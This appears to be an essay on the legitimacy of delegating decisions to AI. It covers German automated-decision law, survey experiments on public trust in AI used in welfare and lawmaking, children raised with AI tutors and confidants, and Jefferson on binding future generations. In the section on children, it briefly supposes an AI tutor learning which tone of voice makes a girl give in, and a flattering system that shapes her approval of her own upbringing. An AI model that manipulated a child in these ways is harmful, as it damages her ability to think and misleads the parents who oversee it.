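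Since 1 January 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. This limits the scope of automation well and keeps matters of judgment with officials. A separate rule for social benefits is looser. It doesn't mention discretion, and it permits full automation whenever nothing in the case calls for an official. But the authority must consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. For instance, it can't ignore a claimant's statement that she missed an appointment because of her father's funeral. Parliament wrote both rules with programs that follow fixed rules in mind, and "no discretion" is harder to apply to a system that can assess a claimant's reasons.

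In California, Maggy Krell, a Democratic state assembly member, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and for help with drafting, Krell explained in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Two-thirds of both chambers would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because she wanted voters to decide.

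A law made in breach of the amendment would be invalid, but Krell did not say how anyone would prove a breach. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule has to be precise about who may not use what. Lawmakers have used ChatGPT to draft parts of bills since at least 2023, and the final text doesn't show how much thought they gave it. They also sometimes adopt bills that lobbyists wrote, with little or no change. The amendment would affect only bills copied from a chatbot, although a member who copies a lobbyist's bill without reading it gives up just as much judgment.

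## How affected people judge delegated decisions

Political scientists and psychologists study perceived legitimacy by asking people affected by a transfer of power, such as benefits claimants, what they think of it, or at least asking people who might one day be in their position. Courts and parliaments can decide whether the transfer is lawful without consulting them.

### Trust, fairness, acceptance and control

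Researchers rarely ask people directly whether a decision-maker has the right to decide. They usually ask whether people trust an institution, find a decision or procedure fair, accept the result, or feel in control of what happens to them. One person's answers to these questions can differ. A claimant may think a refusal is unfair but accept it because an appeal would take a year. A driver may trust the firm's software to share out the early shifts evenly and still feel she has lost control of her week.

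*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Many of the studies measured whether people thought the outcomes were fair. Others measured people's views of the explanations they received or of the procedure, such as whether it was consistent and whether anyone could revoke a decision. Fairness scores from different studies may therefore measure different things. The evidence also came from few places, with 23 of the studies conducted in the United States and only one each in South Korea and China. Only seven studies were about work, especially hiring.

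Many experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imaginary situation. Researchers give different versions to randomly chosen groups, for example one with an official and one with an AI system. Apart from chance, any difference in the average answers must come from the difference in the text. But respondents react to a description for a few minutes, with nothing at stake. They read that the system decides claims within a day, while a real claimant has to find out how it behaves, perhaps by missing a rent payment, and may never learn that software refused her claim.

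In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud, relying on an algorithm that disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The outcry led the government to resign in 2021. Researchers could hardly have used a vignette written before the scandal to predict this reaction, because they would have had to know about the errors to describe them.

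### Five versions of the same office

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the UK to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each person read one description of each, in random order. For every description, the researchers randomly picked one of five versions:

1. Officials or judges do the work.
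2. An AI system does much of it, with benefits such as speed and consistency.
3. The AI system brings the same benefits, but the government has come to depend on it and is losing the human expertise to check it (dependency).
4. The AI system brings the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions (contestability).
5. The AI system brings the same benefits, but nobody can tell how it decides (assessability).

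After each description, people used a 1-to-7 scale to rate two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control over its decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

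Describing only the benefits raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. Someone can be glad of a faster tax refund and still be uneasy that nobody read her tax return. The dependency version had a much larger effect on felt control. The share of people whose felt loss of control was above the scale's midpoint rose from 45.4% in the human version to 81.6%. In each of the three versions that mentioned a risk, roughly two-thirds or more of the respondents wanted the government to use less AI.

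Trust probably rose partly because the experiment made the officials look bad. In the welfare descriptions, officials often take four to six weeks and sometimes overlook documents, while the AI system often approves simple claims within 24 hours and removes human bias. Trust might have risen just as much if the ministry had hired more officials and answered within a day, but the experiment didn't test this.

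The dependency version also describes much more than dependency. In the welfare case, the ministry has laid off many officials, the system has made systematic errors with self-employed people whose incomes are irregular, and experts are warning of danger. Respondents may have been reacting to the errors or the layoffs. One tax description also states that "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and a later question asks whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Some respondents who agreed may only have been showing that they had read the text.

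Some results are weaker for welfare alone. Neither dependency nor poor contestability lowered trust by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because trust was already low, at 2.97, when officials did the work. The benefits-only version raised felt loss of control by 0.23 points, just short of significance, although Wuttke and colleagues describe this effect as robust in all three domains. Dependency, however, raised felt loss of control by 1.20 points. The evidence that dependency makes people feel less in control is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them trust the government less.

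### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues use these results to support a hypothesis they call "failure by success". Suppose the welfare ministry introduces an AI system and payments arrive sooner. Claimants are pleased, so the ministry automates more of its work and lets officials go. Some years later, it no longer has the expertise to check the system or do without it. When the public notices, trust falls below where it started.

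The averages fit this explanation. Compared with the human version, trust was half a point higher when people read only about benefits and half a point lower when they also read about dependency. But respondents typically finished the survey in under seven minutes, and none had spent five years with a system that worked well before discovering that nobody could replace it.

A one-off survey can't show whether governments will become dependent in this way, whether people will notice if they do, or how people would react to learning about the problem gradually. They might get used to the system and mind less than the respondents did, or mind more because its errors had cost them money. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to follow the same claimants for several years, preferably while some benefits offices adopted the system earlier than others. They would also need to record how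 many officials could still decide a claim, since the hypothesis is about what happens to the ministry as well as what people think of it.

### Politicians, algorithms and mixtures of the two

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment from April 2019 in which 572 volunteers from a German online panel read about the European Union's budget, then about €160 billion a year. One group read that politicians decided how to spend it, another that an algorithm did, and a third that an algorithm made proposals for politicians to pass. All three groups saw the same pie chart of the spending.

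The volunteers then judged three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is about whether citizens can influence a decision, throughput legitimacy about whether the process is fair and appropriate, and output legitimacy about the results. The study measured output legitimacy by asking separately whether the process would achieve the budget's goals and whether people accepted the decision. The table shows how far the ratings for each arrangement differed from those for decisions by politicians, on five-point scales.

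| Measure | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 (r = 0.25) | −0.26 (r = 0.13) |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 (r = 0.15) | no significant difference |
| Achieving the goals | −0.22 (r = 0.11) | no significant difference |
| Accepting the decision | −0.35 (r = 0.15) | no significant difference |

These effects are mostly small. The effect size r runs from 0 to 1 here, and by a common rule of thumb 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Starke and Lünich had expected the algorithm to do better than politicians on results, but people liked the same budget less when they believed an algorithm had drawn it up. The politicians scored only about 1.9 out of 5 for input legitimacy.

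The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it took place before most people had used a chatbot, and its volunteers were unusually well educated. A follow-up with a more representative sample found something similar. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council selected the sites, and in the other an AI system proposed them, partly from data on what residents would accept. A regional authority made the final decision in both. People rated the council version slightly higher on input legitimacy, but their judgments of the process and the results did not detectably differ. It is surprising that the council's advantage was so small, since residents could speak in the council, while the AI system only estimated their views.

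The still limited evidence from outside Europe points the same way. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, people were more willing to let AI help members of parliament decide than to let it decide in their place, which British respondents especially opposed. Right-leaning people were more favourable than others in the UK but not in Japan, so political leaning does not predict these attitudes in the same way everywhere.

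*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025 about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies whose features vary at random. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI, and they tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies. The experiment didn't test whether people would accept a particular AI decision, but it suggests that people outside rich democracies also want public control over AI.

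Approval of AI that assists people depends on what respondents imagine the human doing. In the German experiments, respondents read that politicians or a public authority had the final word. In the British tax and welfare descriptions with poor contestability, officials also had to approve each decision, but they had too many to review properly and approved most unread. In the tax case, trust fell well below the level for human decisions. A ministry that advertises human approval may therefore get the good ratings of a mixed system while running one that is closer to automatic, at least until people find out.

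### What workers react to

Suppose the logistics firm's AI system dismisses a driver, nobody answers the phone when she calls, and no one had consulted the staff about the system. If she tells a survey that the system is illegitimate, researchers can't tell from her answer which of these she objects to. She might have been just as angry if a human manager had sacked her. Experiments can separately vary the outcome, whether a human or an AI system decides, whether workers can reach someone afterwards, and whether staff were consulted.

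People care whether a human or an AI makes a decision about them, but how much they care depends on the task. Min Kyung Lee, a human-computer interaction researcher, reported in 2018 that people found algorithms about as fair as human managers at assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. This fits the European survey in which people objected far more to automatic dismissal than to automatic scheduling. The software company Workday reported in 2025 that 75% of the people it surveyed were comfortable working alongside AI agents, but only 30% were comfortable being managed by one. Workday sells such software and surveyed company decision-makers, so workers such as drivers may well be less comfortable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a survey of 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were positive about AI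 decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

In 2023, researchers told more than 1,500 American workers on Amazon's MTurk marketplace whether they had got a task paying $3 or one paying $1, rather than asking them to imagine such a decision. Those who didn't get the $3 task were told they were less suitable. The message attributed the decision either to an algorithm or to a named member of staff. The decisions were actually random, and everyone did the same work.

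In the 2023 experiment, workers who thought that an algorithm had assigned them were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the task. This conflicts with the 2024 experiment on the same marketplace, which found no significant differences between AI and human managers. The results may differ because workers in the 2023 experiment were told that a person or an algorithm had judged their ability, which is closer to hiring than to scheduling. Some rejected workers objected that an algorithm didn't know them personally, and others made the same complaint about "Danielle", the supposed member of staff.

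People's judgements also depend heavily on the outcome. In an experiment in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistributing money, but they rated humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness. They tolerated decisions that departed from their ideals if some principle could explain them, and reacted very badly to decisions that followed no principle. Similarly, drivers who vote for an AI scheduler may dislike its rotas, but they may put up with a four o'clock start if they can see that everyone takes a turn.

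People seem to judge delegated decisions more favorably when they can reach a human, although most of the evidence comes from public services. Pickering and colleagues describe a British conjoint experiment from 2023 in which people were more supportive of AI-based services that were accurate and transparent and offered an accessible appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved. But people reading about an appeal can assume it works as described, while a real driver who files one may wait three weeks for a reply that repeats the original decision.

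Consulting staff is the least studied of these factors in research on AI, but older work on fairness gives some idea of its effects. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in which students received a work target. Students who could comment before the experimenter set the target found the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still found it fairer than those who could not comment at all.

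That result should worry anyone who uses perceived fairness to judge a consultation, because a firm could improve its scores by listening politely to drivers and then ignoring them. An experiment by Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, raises the same concern. It tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences beside predicted support for the policy. Among 181 participants, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. A works council could use such a display to help day drivers understand why the night drivers won a vote, but a firm could also use it to make drivers feel better about a rota it had already fixed.

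None of these experiments varied all four factors together. Doing so would take 16 versions, one for each combination of human or AI decision-maker, good or bad outcome, human contact or none, and consultation or none. Such an experiment would show, for example, whether a driver whom the firm had consulted minds being dismissed by an AI less than other drivers do, or minds it more because she expected better treatment.

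### Distrusted officials and distrusted ministries

People's preference for human decision-makers can depend on who the human is and how biased they expect humans to be. In one set of experiments on allocating scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, yet they still preferred human decision-makers. That preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias. Similarly, in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of Americans thought AI would be better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, but 71% opposed letting it make the final hiring decision. In another experiment, people from racial minorities preferred a minority official to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and an official from outside their own group.

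In surveys, people who distrust the government are generally less likely to welcome AI as a replacement for its officials. Pickering and colleagues found that people who trust the government are more accepting of AI in parliament. In the OECD's 2025 survey, people with more trust in government were also more optimistic about its use of AI. In the same survey, 35% of people were not confident that AI in government would bring any of six listed benefits, such as lower costs and fair treatment. The figure was 40% among people who felt they might face discrimination.

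These findings can both be true, because distrusting an official is different from distrusting the ministry that employs her. A claimant who thinks one clerk is prejudiced may prefer a decision made by software. If she thinks the ministry wants to cut her payments, she has no reason to prefer its software, since the ministry chose that too. AI may therefore appeal to people who have had trouble with particular officials, but it is unlikely to win the trust of people who think the government is against them. The OECD found that optimism about AI in government was most strongly associated with confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately.

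### From approval to legitimacy

Suppose a survey finds that 90% of claimants approve of the ministry's AI system. The ministry might argue as follows:

1. Most claimants accept the system.
2. If most of the people whom a system governs accept it, it has the right to decide their cases.
3. So the system has the right to decide their cases.

The second premise is too strong. The other 10% could be the people with irregular earnings, whose claims the system often gets wrong. An average can also hide disagreement about what a fair system would do. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 1,193 people about algorithms that advise on hiring or bail. Across political and racial groups, people approved of algorithms that treated demographic groups alike and condemned those that favoured historically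 privileged ones. But liberals and conservatives disagreed about hiring algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups, and racial minorities and the majority disagreed about bail algorithms that did so.

Approval also depends on what people have heard. In the study that gave online workers an algorithm as a boss, the workers also rated eight expert comments, some of them about AI. Days later, those who had read mostly positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than others to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Mostly negative comments lowered support by 8 points. Even people who were initially sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading positive comments. Changing one's mind in response to new information is reasonable, but it means that a ministry could raise approval by publishing its successes and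 not its errors.

Disapproval is not conclusive either. Starke and Lünich point out that people may reject an algorithm even if it is fair, transparent and produces good results. If the claimants disliked a system only because they had confused it with an older one that made serious mistakes, the ministry would not lose its right to use it.

Surveys are still useful, partly because people who reject a system may refuse to cooperate with it, and partly because their complaints can point to real faults. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists several things that make administrative power recognisably rightful: agencies should give reasons people can understand, keep records that a court can review, give people a say in forming the rules, and make clear which humans are accountable. Inspectors can check whether a ministry does these things, while surveys can measure whether claimants believe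 it does. Claimants may approve of a system because they wrongly believe that someone reads their appeals. They may also be unaware of an appeals process that works well, in which case the ministry needs to write clearer letters.

Even well-informed approval is what Simmons called an attitude, not an act of consent. A claimant who ticks "satisfied" on a questionnaire has given her opinion of the system without agreeing to be bound by it.

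## Parents, children and the right to an open future

A six-year-old whose parents delegate her teaching and guidance to an AI system can't consent to the arrangement, and she can't leave home. She will also form many of her values while talking to the system, whereas a welfare claimant who fills in a questionnaire about an AI system formed most of hers before it arrived. If someone asks the child at thirty what she thinks of the arrangement, she will judge it using values that the system partly shaped.

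Parents have always made choices for children too young to object, including their language, food, school and religion, because somebody has to. Parental authority therefore can't rest on the child's consent, and many philosophers have tried to base its limits on what parents owe the adult the child will become.

### Rights held in trust

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed the best-known limit on what adults may decide for a child in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Adults have rights that a small child can't use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg argued that parents and others must save these rights for her until she grows up, much as a trustee looks after an heir's money. He called them "rights-in-trust", and together they make up the child's "right to an open future". Someone can violate these rights years before the child can exercise them. A two-month-old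 baby can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so.

His test case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from the Amish, a Christian community that farms and keeps apart from modern life, refused to send their 14- and 15-year-old children to high school, and the state prosecuted them. The court ruled for the fathers. The majority held that the fathers' religious freedom outweighed one or two more years of school, since the Amish trained their teenagers for farm work and had supported themselves in America for over 200 years. The majority said its ruling rested on the parents' freedom, not the children's.

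Justice White agreed with the result but called the question close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that he would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Justice Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the children's own futures were at stake and that the courts should have asked for their views. Frieda Yoder, the only child who had testified, agreed with her parents, so Douglas accepted the ruling in her father's case and dissented in the other two.

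According to Bandman's *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), Feinberg sided with White, not with Douglas as one might expect, because two years of school made little difference to the children but might decide whether the sect survived. (LSE's *An education in diversity* (2017) puts Feinberg on Wisconsin's side, but Bandman quotes him as denying that the decision against Wisconsin was mistaken.) Bandman finds Feinberg's position inconsistent, since a child who misses those two years may never go back to school.

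American courts still often favour parents. In June 2025, parents who had relied heavily on the Amish case won *Mahmoud v. Taylor* in the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025), the court held that a school must let children opt out of "LGBTQ+-inclusive" books. Both rulings limit what a state may impose on families, but they do not settle what happens when a child disagrees with her parents, which the majority in the Amish case deliberately left open.

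### Enough options, or as many as possible

Feinberg's essay supports two readings. He wants education to send a child into the world "with as many open opportunities as possible", but elsewhere he objects only to conduct that closes "certain key options". Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), calls these the strong and moderate interpretations. Most later writers prefer the moderate one, which holds that parents owe a child a reasonable range of options and the skills to choose among them.

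The strong reading, on which a child is entitled to as many options as possible, leads to odd results. Millum imagines a popular sect that admits only people who were baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home, free of charge, and Graeme refuses. She can now never join, but hardly anyone would say he has violated her rights. Shamina takes an attractive job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. On the strong reading, she would have had to turn the job down.

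Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing is neutral. Parents steer a child by what they show her, what they leave out and their tone of voice. A suburban childhood makes it hard to become Amish, just as an Amish childhood makes it hard to become a physicist. A child who tries a new hobby every month learns a lot about variety but little about devoting herself to one pursuit. The majority in the Amish case similarly worried that by requiring two more years of school, the state would "influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child".

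Mills's objection defeats the strong reading but is much weaker against the moderate one. All upbringings steer children, but some are much easier to leave than others. A girl who reads well and knows people with other beliefs has a better chance of leaving a farm, or a suburb, than a girl who doesn't. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, defends a duty of roughly this kind. In one of her cases, a child wants to attend a church meeting, and Lotz argues that the child's atheist parents should not prevent it.

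### Is there such a right?

The moderate reading does not say which options are enough. Feinberg's idea was attractive because it seemed to let people work out what children are owed from adult rights that almost everyone accepts. Millum reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Adults' autonomy rights protect certain choices.
2. If a right protects someone's choice, nobody else may make that choice without a very strong justification.
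3. A child who grows into an autonomous adult will have these rights.
4. So nobody may make those choices for her when she is an adult, without a very strong justification.
5. So nobody may make them for her now, without a very strong justification.

Millum rejects the last step because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she has permission, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A six-year-old has made no autonomous decision to respect. The comparison with the baby's legs is also misleading. Cutting them off violates a right he already has over his body, and it takes away his capacity to walk, not just some opportunities to walk.

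One can partly defend the argument. Unlike Amitabh, the child can't yet answer for herself. An unconscious patient can't either, and if her doctor can safely postpone a cosmetic operation until she wakes up, the doctor should, because the decision is hers. Parents likewise have a reason to leave the child any decision that can wait, such as a tattoo or a lifelong vow. But most of an upbringing can't wait. A child has to learn some language and some manners before she is old enough to choose them.

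Millum (2025) goes further in *No right to an open future*, arguing that there is no compelling case for a distinct right of this kind. Where claims about it are justified, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights can support them. That seems correct in theory, though the phrase "open future" may still remind parents that a child's interests include those she will have as an adult.

In the earlier paper, Millum also distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable ways of shaping what people want. Adults have no right to have their preferences left alone, so shaping a child's preferences can't violate such a right in advance. Persuading someone to give up whisky by explaining the cancer risk is fine, but hypnotising him without his consent is generally wrong. Brainwashing a child wrongs her because it damages her ability to think. By that standard, an AI tutor may give a girl reasons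 not to lie, but it must not work out which tone of voice makes her give in and then use it.

### What the grown child could accept

The philosopher Matthew Clayton sets a stricter limit. Franklin-Hall (2019), in *What Parents May Teach their Children*, explains that Clayton starts from Rawls's view that governments should justify coercion by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept, not by one religion or one ideal of the good life. Clayton thinks parents are in a similar position because they coerce children who did not choose to join the family, and affect those children's whole lives. He concludes that parents should raise a child only on grounds she could accept as an adult, whatever religion or philosophy she then holds.

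On this view, parents may teach a child to be fair and to reason well, and they needn't hide their own beliefs. But they may not use their authority to make her a Catholic or an atheist. She should be the one who decides whether to enter a faith, and being able to leave it later isn't enough. Clayton also thinks people find it painful to reject what they were brought up to believe, because it can feel like betraying their parents. He would not have the law enforce this duty inside the home, but in *Independence for Children* (Clayton 2025) he argues for phasing out religious schools.

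Franklin-Hall replies that whatever parents do, they are partly responsible for their child's first outlook, and that a supposedly neutral upbringing may strongly dispose her towards a liberal outlook. *Parental education and public reason* (2013) accepts that arrangements for upbringing must be justifiable to everyone, but argues that raising a child in one's own view of the good life can be justified in this way. Other critics say that parents who couldn't share their deepest convictions would be less close to their children, or that passing on those convictions is part of the parents' own good life.

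Those last two arguments are good reasons to let a father teach his daughter his religion, but they are much weaker when he delegates the teaching. They share something when he takes her to the mosque, much less when software teaches her to pray while he is at work, and perhaps nothing when the software teaches its developer's ideals instead. Parents' freedom to teach their own values therefore depends partly on a relationship that they can't delegate to an AI system, however closely it follows their wishes.

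### The adult who approves

A grown child's approval of her upbringing can't show that it was better than the alternative, because she could have come to approve of either. Bandman argues that overriding one set of Amish parents would not clearly have wronged them, because they and their daughter Barbara could have been grateful afterwards. But Barbara might have been just as grateful at thirty if she had stayed on the farm. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, describes the same problem for future devices that reshape people's experience by altering brain activity. Someone might seek relief from distress and end up content but indifferent to things she once loved. Fekete counts that contentment as part of the outcome to be judged, not as independent evidence that the outcome is good.

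In some cases, approval could even be a bad sign. Suppose that 95% of people whom a flattering AI system brought up would approve of their upbringing, compared with 80% of people whose system taught them to question everything, including itself. A woman is equally likely to have had either system. If she approves, the probability that she had the flattering one rises from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

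and if she disapproves, it falls to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

With these invented numbers, a grown child who complains about her upbringing has probably had the better one.

Clayton's standard avoids this circle because it depends on what the adult could reasonably reject, not on what she happens to like. Under this standard, a woman's contentment as a Catholic does not justify her parents' decision to raise her as one. The drawback is that someone else has to decide what counts as reasonable, so her own opinion matters little, as with the imaginary agreements of hypothetical consent.

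A more useful question is what the child will be able to do. Can she fairly describe other ways of living? Does she know anyone who lives differently? What could she still change at eighteen, and how much would she have to give up to change it? The answers depend much less on whether she likes how she turned out, and they vary greatly with what her parents delegate.

### A tutor that the parents supervise

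In the mildest version of the case, the parents choose the subjects, sit in on some lessons and read the reports, while the AI system explains fractions and listens to the girl read. The main concern is whether she learns to do fractions and read on her own. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, cites an OECD warning that AI can improve pupils' performance on a task without improving their learning.

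Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam they took unaided. Students whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as the students without AI. The students were much older than six and used a model now several generations old, but the result suggests that the design of the tutor matters more than whether a child has one.

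At eighteen she could fill a gap in her maths with a course or two. A habit of asking for help before trying would be harder to break, though plenty of adults have done it. Her parents can also notice the problem when she is seven and change tutors. This version is much like hiring a human tutor, and it falls well within ordinary parental authority.

### An AI that chooses the curriculum

In the second version, the parents ask for a good education and the AI system decides what that means. Millum points out that some skills are very hard to acquire later. The system's choices could therefore keep the girl from acquiring a native accent in French or becoming a professional violinist, even if she took up French or the violin twelve years later, at eighteen.

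She may also not know what she missed. Suppose that at six she is slightly better at arithmetic than at painting. The system gives her more arithmetic, she improves, and it gives her still more. By the time she is ten, it has strong evidence that she has a talent for mathematics, but it created much of that evidence itself. Feinberg thought people were most likely to fulfil themselves if their upbringing developed their strongest natural talents. An AI system could follow that advice more thoroughly than any parent. Millum's objection, that a shy child benefits from practising her social skills and a lazy one from exercise, therefore becomes more pressing.

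School boards also choose subjects for children who can't object, but they usually publish the curriculum, and thousands of parents can argue about it. If an AI system designs a curriculum for one girl, her parents may be the only people who can question it. They would need a regular list of what the system had dropped and why, and they should probably insist on some hours for things she is bad at.

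Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that even if AI carried out every task perfectly, people would still need to learn to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or revise an arrangement, and take part in shared practices. A system that makes every choice for the girl gives her little practice at setting goals. Her parents could let her pick one lesson a week at seven and most of the timetable by fifteen.

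Teenagers already object to some uses of AI that adults choose for them. Zhu analysed 11,083 posts about AI from Reddit's forum for teenagers, written from January 2023 to July 2026. Some complained about teachers who set AI-generated assignments, and one said they had been accused of using AI because an essay contained an em dash. Posts about personal control and safety, including faked images, also became more common relative to other topics. People who post on Reddit are not typical teenagers, and these complaints were about schools and strangers, not parents. Still, they support Douglas's view that adolescents often have firm opinions about their education and that adults should ask what they think.

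### An AI as confidant and source of rules

In the third version the girl tells the AI system her secrets, asks it whether stealing is always wrong and goes to bed when it tells her to. Her parents read the summaries. This arrangement puts some basic abilities at risk: trusting people and judging when not to, making up after a quarrel, and breaking a rule and then facing the person who made it.

Parents seem wary of AI that joins in children's make-believe. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 10 American parents, who opposed such AI unless they clearly understood how it worked and how it would influence their children in the long run. They feared that children would lose imagination, become attached to the AI and spend less time with people, and that they themselves would be unable to manage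 its use. But they also thought it might help them join in family games. Ten parents are too few to show how common these views are, and what parents say in an interview may differ from what they do after a long day at work.

Some evidence supports the fear that children will become attached to AI. Oh and colleagues describe a study in which toys simulated emotions and remembered things, and children treated them as social beings even when the toys responded in unexpected ways. In another study they describe, some teenagers who began using companion chatbots for creative play became strongly attached to them and overused them. One teenager in Zhu's collection asked, "Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" Another felt appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini but concluded that talking to them was like talking to a mirror. The long-term effects of confiding in an AI system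 from the age of six are unknown, because no child who has done so has grown up yet.

At eighteen she could delete the app in a minute, but she would find it harder to undo twelve years of practising friendship with something that never gets bored or needs comforting. If Clayton is right that rejecting one's parents' faith hurts, rejecting the rules of a lifelong confidant might hurt too, and she might have nobody else to discuss them with. The supplier could also change or withdraw the confidant when she was nine, without asking her or her parents.

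The parents therefore have a weak claim to delegate this much. They may decide who looks after their daughter, and many parents rely heavily on grandparents or nannies. But those people can love her, disagree with her parents in front of her, and still be there when she is grown up.

### Children with less help at home

So far the comparison has been with parents who could help their children themselves. Some parents can't, and for their children the alternative to an AI tutor may be no tutor. A mother who left school at eleven can't explain algebra, and a father who works nights is asleep when his son gets home.

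The World Bank reported in 2025 on an after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students practised English with an AI chatbot while teachers guided them. After six weeks, students with a place in the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than other students on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. They also had extra lessons and more attention from teachers, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the chatbot. Yao writes that AI can translate and support disabled users. Oh and colleagues mention that a voice agent may help shy or anxious children to join in play.

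On the moderate reading of an open future, a child with no other help might lose more options without an AI tutor than with one. Parents who refuse AI on principle are also making a choice for their child, who may resent it when she applies to university.

Delegating a child's protection can make sense too. Haber and Harel Ben Shahar (2021), in *Algorithmic Parenting*, support software that detects signs of danger in a child's online activity and alerts her parents or, in extreme cases, blocks the content. They argue that it can at least protect against acute risks when a child lacks a meaningful relationship with her parents. But they insist that it should never replace open communication between parents and children.

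Even the third version may be better than nothing for a child whose parents ignore or frighten her. But if she seems content with her AI confidant, teachers and relatives may be less likely to notice that she has nobody else. The system would serve her better if it also tried to find her a person to talk to, such as an aunt or a football coach.

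## Binding successors through automated institutions

A child can undo some of what her parents delegated once she leaves home. People who inherit an institution may never get that chance, because its founders can keep control after they die by leaving rules that their successors cannot easily change. This kind of control by earlier people over later ones is called the dead hand.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

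In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a thing and take its produce without using it up, so its holder may sell an orchard's apples but not fell the trees. Jefferson argued that if a man could leave his land burdened with debts after his death, he could spend the income of several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead.

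Jefferson first imagined a generation who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Since real generations overlap, he then used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to model a society in which that many people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. It would have 617,703 members, including 348,417 over the age of 21. Half of these adults would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no debt, law or constitution could validly last longer, and that enforcing one beyond that would be "an act of force, and not of right".

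In one of Jefferson's examples, Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years and promises 12⅝% of the original loan every year after that. The lenders lose nothing by waiting, because this equals 5% annual interest on the debt after it has compounded at 5% for 19 years (0.05 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 0.126). The borrowers spend the money on food and drink, and people who had no part in the deal have to pay the interest. A ministry could do something similar by accepting an AI system free for five years in return for high fees over the next twenty.

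The living can repeal laws they dislike, but Jefferson thought this power was much weaker than an expiry date, because unequal representation, factions and bribery can all keep an unpopular law in force. An expiry date means that a law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it.

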